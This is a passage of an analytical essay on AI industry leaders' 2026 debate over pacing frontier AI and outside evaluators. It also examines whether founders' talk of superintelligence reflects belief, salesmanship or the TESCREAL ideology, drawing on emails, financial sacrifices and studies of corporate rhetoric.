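- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify them.

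Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and it had a reason for not slowing down alone. Suppose three companies are level and one works at half speed for a year. It ends the year six months behind, and the most dangerous new models still arrive on the same date, from the other two. If all three work at half speed, those models arrive later and no company falls behind the others. A company that slows down alone therefore loses ground, and it delays dangerous models very little unless it was in the lead. The same reasoning also lets every company wait for the others indefinitely. The evaluators matter because no company will keep to a shared limit without some way to see whether the others are keeping to it.

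Amodei's position had changed quickly. In his January essay he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop, and Quartz took his message to be that the prize was too attractive for anyone in the race to slow down. He now also had to explain why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when many people called for one. He said that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, and that trying would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about research, but a pause could also have given governments time to write the rules he was now asking for.

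*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He later explained that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He had suggested that competitors review one another's new models for a week or two, because they understand the technology and have every incentive to find faults. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. He had already proposed a standards body, modelled on the one that American financial firms fund to regulate themselves.

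The leaders of Meta and Nvidia disagreed. Zuckerberg wrote that each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, since it could be sued for any harm. The threat of lawsuits works for ordinary accidents but works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage larger than everything it owns. Anthropic warned its investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all the laboratories, said that market forces were enough and that no new laws were needed.

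Microsoft's leaders took a middle position. Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing and the evaluators, but objected to a few laboratories running the effort. He wanted other countries, other fields and universities to take part. His objection is fair because an agreement among the leading companies to limit progress could also protect them from competitors that are behind. Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who supported Amodei, all had leading laboratories to protect. Suleyman shared the aim but thought Anthropic made the problem harder by treating its model Claude too much like a person.

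In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, in which machines improve themselves with almost no human involvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

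If Mowshowitz is right that self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, the proposed speed limit is hard to reconcile with the prospectus from a few weeks earlier. The two are consistent only if Anthropic means to go as far towards self-improvement as the law allows and wants the law to stop everyone at the same point. Amodei said Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But he thought a general pause was neither possible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

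## Are these statements belief, salesmanship or ideology?

In September 2026 Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and in October his company published a prospectus to sell its shares. People explain statements like his, Hassabis's slogan and Altman's remark about the light cone in three main ways. The founders may mean what they say. They may talk about superintelligence because it attracts staff and money. Or they may be repeating the ideas of a movement that made superintelligence its goal long before anybody knew how to build it.

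A founder's statements can be belief, salesmanship and ideology at once. A founder can pick up an idea from a movement, believe it and then discover that investors like it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes this sort of mixture, in which companies use AGI to stimulate markets and also present it as an ethical obligation. But the three explanations lead to different expectations about how founders behave, so what founders have done can count for or against each one.

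### Taking the founders at their word

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher at Google, argued in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that OpenAI's behaviour made sense if its leaders believed what they said. He drafted the post in March 2019, the day after OpenAI announced its cap on profits, and published it in 2020. He reasoned that if AGI could arrive soon through a great deal of computing and a few new insights, OpenAI would need more money than it had, investors would need some hope of a return, and the cap and the nonprofit board would be ways to protect the mission. Irpan himself did not expect AGI soon. He gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2045, a date he later changed to 2035.

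He thought OpenAI's defenders misunderstood its critics. The defenders kept explaining the argument for AGI to people who already understood it but did not think OpenAI believed it. He assumed that people with long experience in machine learning had seen many companies mislead investors with big promises, and OpenAI looked much the same from the outside. Each side found it hard to imagine that the other was sincere.

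Belief explains OpenAI's decision to take investment in 2019, but so does a need for money, since a company that only wanted to grow would also have sought investment. The cap on investors' returns is harder to explain by a need for money, although a limit of 100 times the original stake was too high to put off many investors.

Fear of AI is also common among people with much less to sell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but the founders' marketing clearly did not create the worry.

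### Words that sell

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that OpenAI and similar companies seized on the term AGI in the 2010s, and that it later became, in the technology journalist Brian Merchant's words, "central to their marketing efforts". Legg was using the term in 2002, when he had nothing to market, so it cannot have originated as a sales tool. Its sales value could still be a reason companies kept using it.

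*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports the linguist Emily Bender's argument that companies, in their marketing, use the benefits of specific, well-defined tools to justify building "everything machines", and so give AGI undeserved credit. DeepMind is open to this criticism when it presents AlphaFold, a specialised system, as a step towards solving everything else.

Others find it hard to tell whether the founders are selling something or are just naive. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of Altman's statements seem like "hustles" or "pitches", and that if he means them, they read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel. In a 2025 blog post, for example, he imagined humanoid robots running the whole supply chain that makes more robots.

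Warnings can be salesmanship too, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that talk of extinction mainly distracts from the concentration of data and computing power in a few companies. He also thinks a speculative bubble has inflated this talk, with huge spending on hardware hiding disappointing revenues. His argument about distraction doesn't depend on the claim about revenues, which looks weaker now that Anthropic's annualized revenue alone had passed $40 billion by the second quarter of 2026.

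*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that a company using such warnings as a strategy would risk bringing more regulation on itself. That is a real drawback, unless the company expects the rules to hurt smaller rivals more. Most large companies also seem to see no advantage in admitting danger. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any, and that those that do gain little credit and may attract criticism. However, a company that builds AI has a reason to boast about how powerful it is, unlike a bank or a supermarket chain.

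### An ideology older than the companies

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the best-known version of the ideology argument in a 2024 paper. They asked what was driving the race to build AGI, and their answer was "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living much longer.
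- **Extropianism:** an early organised form of transhumanism, committed to perpetual progress.
- **Singularitarianism:** machines that outthink people are coming fairly soon and will transform the world.
- **Cosmism:** people will merge with their technology and spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism:** the community around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason.
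- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can.
- **Longtermism:** effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the case made by Gebru and Torres, who drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They argue that all seven movements go back to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and that many people belong to several of them at once. The movements also share a picture of the future in which AGI brings either utopia or doom. Gebru and Torres find the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes and preoccupation with IQ among current members, and say that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into these causes.

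They conclude that nobody can make an AGI safe, because a machine that is supposed to do anything has no specification to test it against, such as the traffic a bridge has to carry. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the DAIR Institute, the research group Gebru founded, adds that the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

Torres had given evidence about particular founders a year earlier, in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Altman was one of 25 people who signed up with Nectome, a company that preserves brains in the hope that they can later be uploaded to a computer. He also invested $180 million, at first secretly, in a company that aims to lengthen human life. When explaining why AGI had to be safe, he wrote that "galaxies are indeed at risk". Musk called a book on longtermism "a close match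 for my philosophy". Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but considers the ideology no less important.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, reaches a similar conclusion in *More Everything Forever* (2025) by examining the science. He argues that space colonies, digital immortality and an imminent superintelligence are far less plausible than their supporters think. In his view, these futures appeal to technology billionaires partly because they make growing their companies look like a duty to humanity. But people can sincerely believe in things that are physically impossible, so Becker's scientific arguments bear more on whether the founders are right than on whether they are honest.

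The journalist Karen Hao focuses more on power. Her history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), compares AI companies with colonial empires, which justified taking land and labour as a civilising mission. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) cites her account of how Altman spoke of companies as religions and Sutskever reinterpreted "openness" as openness in spirit. Hao argues that unenforceable ethical statements make secrecy seem normal and disguise a company's retreat from its earlier promises. A mission can have these effects whether or not the people who promote it believe in it.

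### How much the TESCREAL label explains

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is a long reply published in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Both sides have a personal connection to the dispute, since Torres used to be a longtermist.

Brennan accepts that people who disagree about AI often share assumptions they rarely notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that everyone who holds one of these ideas holds all of them, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

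Brennan also argues that the main disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within thirty years has reason to worry about the eight billion people alive today, without any theory about trillions of future people. This is a strong reply to the claim that longtermism explains the fear of AI, but a weaker reply to the claim that these movements explain the wish to build AGI, because the fear alone would be a reason not to build it.

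Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. The ideologies overlap so much that this definition is easy to meet, and it covers people who want opposite things. The ideologies' roots in eugenics are also a poor guide to what anyone believes now. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the idea of statistical correlation, and using correlation doesn't make someone a eugenicist.

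As a history of contacts, though, the account fits Legg, Altman and Musk well, because all three knew Bostrom's work. It fits Hassabis less well, because he was interested in thinking machines long before he met Legg. Eddie Wu of Alibaba talks about superintelligence much as the Americans do but has no known connection to these communities. He may have picked up the ideas from American companies, which would show that people can talk this way without joining the movement.

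### Three tests

Each explanation predicts something about what founders say in private, what they give up for their beliefs, and how their statements change when the audience changes or money is at stake.

| | Private words | Costs | Audience and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Much the same as in public | Founders give up money or power when the belief requires it | The emphasis changes, but the main claims do not |
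| Salesmanship | More modest, or mostly about business | Founders accept only costs that pay for themselves | The claims grow when the company needs money |
| Ideology | Much the same, with the movement's ideas and vocabulary | Founders make sacrifices for a distant future | Rival companies make similar claims over many years |

Belief and ideology predict nearly the same things, because an ideology partly explains where a belief came from. The tests distinguish salesmanship from the other two better than they distinguish belief from ideology.

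The founders' private emails suggest that they believed what they said. Between 2015 and 2018 they wrote about AGI as something they might really build and argued bitterly over who would control it, which would be odd if they had made it up for the public. The emails also contain some salesmanship. Sutskever, for example, justified sharing research partly because it helped with recruitment. The released emails discuss Google, money and control much more than future generations or distant galaxies, which counts somewhat against longtermism as the main motive.

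### What founders have paid

Accepting a loss is good evidence of belief only if it does not bring an equally valuable gain. In February 2026 Anthropic accepted a large loss. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that the company refused to let the US government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. President Trump and his defence secretary responded by declaring Anthropic a threat to the supply chain and barring it, and any business that used it, from government contracts. Other companies, including OpenAI, quickly offered to take its place.

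Anthropic's fight with the government may have earned it some goodwill among staff and customers, but it made little sense as marketing. Its leaders were evidently willing to lose money over a principle. But that principle had little to do with superintelligence, since someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology could also object to mass surveillance.

The record on AGI itself is more mixed. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with simple greed, although he was already rich, and running OpenAI gave him considerable influence. The $180 million he put into extending human life is a sign of real interest in transhumanist goals, but he might also profit from it. OpenAI accepted a cap on its investors' returns when the cap cost little and removed it once it cost a lot, as one would expect if the cap were salesmanship. Irpan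 records that critics were already asking in March 2019 how anyone could know that the cap of 100 times would not be raised to 1,000.

*ASI existential risk*, an essay about why experts disagree over the danger, calls explanations based on self-interest "too glib", because many prominent people who worry about AI make large financial sacrifices. This is a fair defence of researchers who turn down well-paid jobs, but a weaker one of the founders, most of whom have become far richer or more powerful while worrying about AI.

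A founder can sincerely fear that AI will cause human extinction and still build it, although critics sometimes say that anyone with that fear would stop. Musk has suggested that he takes part because AI would be built without him. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone if others build it, and a 19 percent chance if he builds it first with more care. He should try to be first. If his joining makes everyone hurry and raises the chance to 22 percent, he should stay out. Founders have an obvious reason to prefer the 19 percent estimate, but they can still believe it sincerely.

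Signing a statement takes much less commitment. In 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it didn't require any of them to change what his company was doing. In March of that year Musk had signed an open letter that went further, calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and in July he announced his own AI company.

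### Do the words change with the audience?

Researchers have only begun to study the companies' language systematically, and most of the evidence still comes from close readings of a few texts. The most structured example is *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), whose title refers to an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complicated social problems. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 influential executives and investors, found 32 suitable texts and chose 14 of them, dated 2017 to 2025. The 14 texts are by seven authors, two each, including Altman, Amodei and Suleyman. Hassabis and Musk had written nothing that met his criteria, because they mostly speak in interviews and short posts.

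Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a utopia or admitting a risk. He counted the labels per 1,000 words, gave some of them double weight, and subtracted the sentences that went against the doctrine from those that supported it. His main results were:

- Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress.
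- Thirteen texts acknowledged a risk, and all 13 went on to justify it, play it down or propose a technical solution. The other text, a manifesto by Andreessen, acknowledged none.
- Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

With only two texts per author, the rise could easily be chance. If every author were as likely to go down as up, at least five of the seven would go up about 23 percent of the time. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that such differences may come from the occasion rather than a change of mind. For instance, Amodei's first text was a speech on safety policy at a government AI safety summit, and his second was an essay about how well things could go.

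The scoring can also classify sincere concern as support for the doctrine. Each sentence that admits a risk counts one point against the doctrine, while each that proposes a technical solution counts two points in favour. A 1,000-word article with five sentences on the dangers of AI and five on technical ways to control it would score 5 against and 10 in favour, and so count as supporting the doctrine, even though a worried engineer might write the same article. Pérez-Urbina does not report that a second person checked his labels.

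*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines only two essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, both from autumn 2024, and finds the same four rhetorical moves in each. Altman and Amodei distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. They present AGI as the next step in history, as when Altman reduces decades of research and spending to the words "deep learning worked". They mention risks but do not let them change the conclusion. Finally, they make their companies seem indispensable while hardly mentioning them.

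Barkett accepts that such essays keep valuations high and regulators friendly, but thinks this doesn't fully explain them. He argues that by writing them, the chief executives also give themselves the authority to speak for humanity's future. He expected competitors to sound different, and takes their similarity as a sign that the style comes from their position as well as their personalities.

But Altman and Amodei are not independent cases. They worked together for years at OpenAI and could have learned to write this way there. They may also have read the same novels. Amodei bases part of his political argument on a book by the science-fiction writer Iain M. Banks, whose Culture series Hassabis has called the best picture of life after AGI. Barkett also underrates how much Amodei's caution lowers his forecast. Amodei was open to a thousand years of biological progress happening in five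 to ten years, but his list of obstacles led him to guess 50 to 100 years' worth instead.

The largest sample comes from Wilfley and colleagues, who collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words for 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases, and read the passages about ethics themselves. Only 16 of the 424 articles (4%) used any form of the word "ethics", compared with 31 of the 180 research publications they checked for it (17%). The difference suggests that OpenAI speaks differently to academics and to the public, although a long paper is also more likely to contain any given word.

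Their figures on benefiting humanity are the most relevant to the founders' claims.

| Mentions on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting humanity | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |

OpenAI's mentions of benefiting humanity suddenly became common in 2023, just after ChatGPT had made the company famous and when it badly needed money for computing. That timing fits salesmanship, but these are raw counts, and OpenAI may simply have published more. Relative to mentions of safety, mentions of benefiting humanity barely changed, from about three per 100 in 2019 to slightly fewer than three in 2024.

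Altman's own writing changed more clearly. In 2015, when he had no AI company to run, he wrote mostly about the danger of superhuman machines. *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, barely mentions risk before returning to the "tremendous" upside. Nine days later, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. Salesmanship would explain this timing. Nine years of rapid progress might also have made a sincere person more hopeful, but by 2026, when progress was even faster, Altman was again warning about concentrated power and agreeing that the industry should slow down. Neither explanation fully accounts for these changes. His belief that AGI was coming seems to have stayed the same, while his emphasis on its risks or benefits changed with the occasion.

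### Who joins an AGI company

Irpan suggested that nearly everyone at a company like OpenAI may believe in AGI because of who chooses to work there, a simpler explanation than the persuasive leader or strong internal ideology that outsiders might infer. A company that announces it will make AGI benefit humanity attracts people who already think AGI is likely enough to act on. Their presence makes the company behave more as if AGI were near, which attracts more people like them and puts off those who expect it to take much longer. He thought this feedback loop was real but not very strong.

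Even one round of selection can have a large effect. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 500 think AGI could come soon. If half of the 500 apply to an AGI company and only 1 percent of the other 9,500 do, the company gets 250 applicants who think AGI could come soon and 95 who don't. If it hired from them at random and never changed anyone's mind, nearly three quarters of its staff would still be believers.

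Staff loyalty is therefore poor evidence about how the founders use language. When OpenAI's employees supported its new structure in 2019, Irpan noted the "obvious sampling biases", since people with doubts were less likely to speak up or to work there. Selection also affects who leads. Investors are unlikely to give billions of dollars to someone who wants to build AGI but thinks it will take a century, so the heads of the leading laboratories would share certain beliefs even if they had never read the same books.

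Selection cannot explain everyone's views. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, writes that the AI safety community convinced several of the most influential AI researchers that AGI was dangerous. If so, persuasion mattered most among a few senior people, and the companies they led may then have filled with people who already agreed.

### Did the warnings create the wish for control?

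According to an argument that the website Digg excerpted in 2026, AI safety writers are partly to blame because they taught their readers that the first superintelligence would settle everything that came after it. Anyone who accepts this will see elections, laws and ordinary scientific progress as minor matters, because the whole future depends on who controls one technology. An ambitious reader may then decide that the most important thing he can do is control it himself.

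Altman came close to saying this about his own industry when he blamed his rivals' and colleagues' behaviour on a "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI. The idea that AGI matters more than anything else also affects people who don't want to own it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, criticises treating superintelligence as destiny and links this to how funders divide their money. It notes that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has put $336 million into alignment-focused AI safety research.

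The argument explains Altman and Musk better than it explains the race as a whole. The large technology companies had commercial reasons to build ever larger systems, and would probably have done so without Bostrom's books. The safety writers also didn't recommend that their readers seize control. Yudkowsky opposed anyone building superintelligence under present conditions, and Bostrom wanted its benefits to be shared by all.

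They also insisted, as Good had, that nobody yet knew how to control such a machine. A reader who took that seriously would see that he might win the race and still not control what he had built. But it is easier to persuade talented people that a technology matters more than anything else than to persuade them that they should not be the ones to build it. Ngo complains that even the researchers the safety community convinced mostly do not seem to think clearly about the problem, and he finds it hard to imagine a coherent strategy behind Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.
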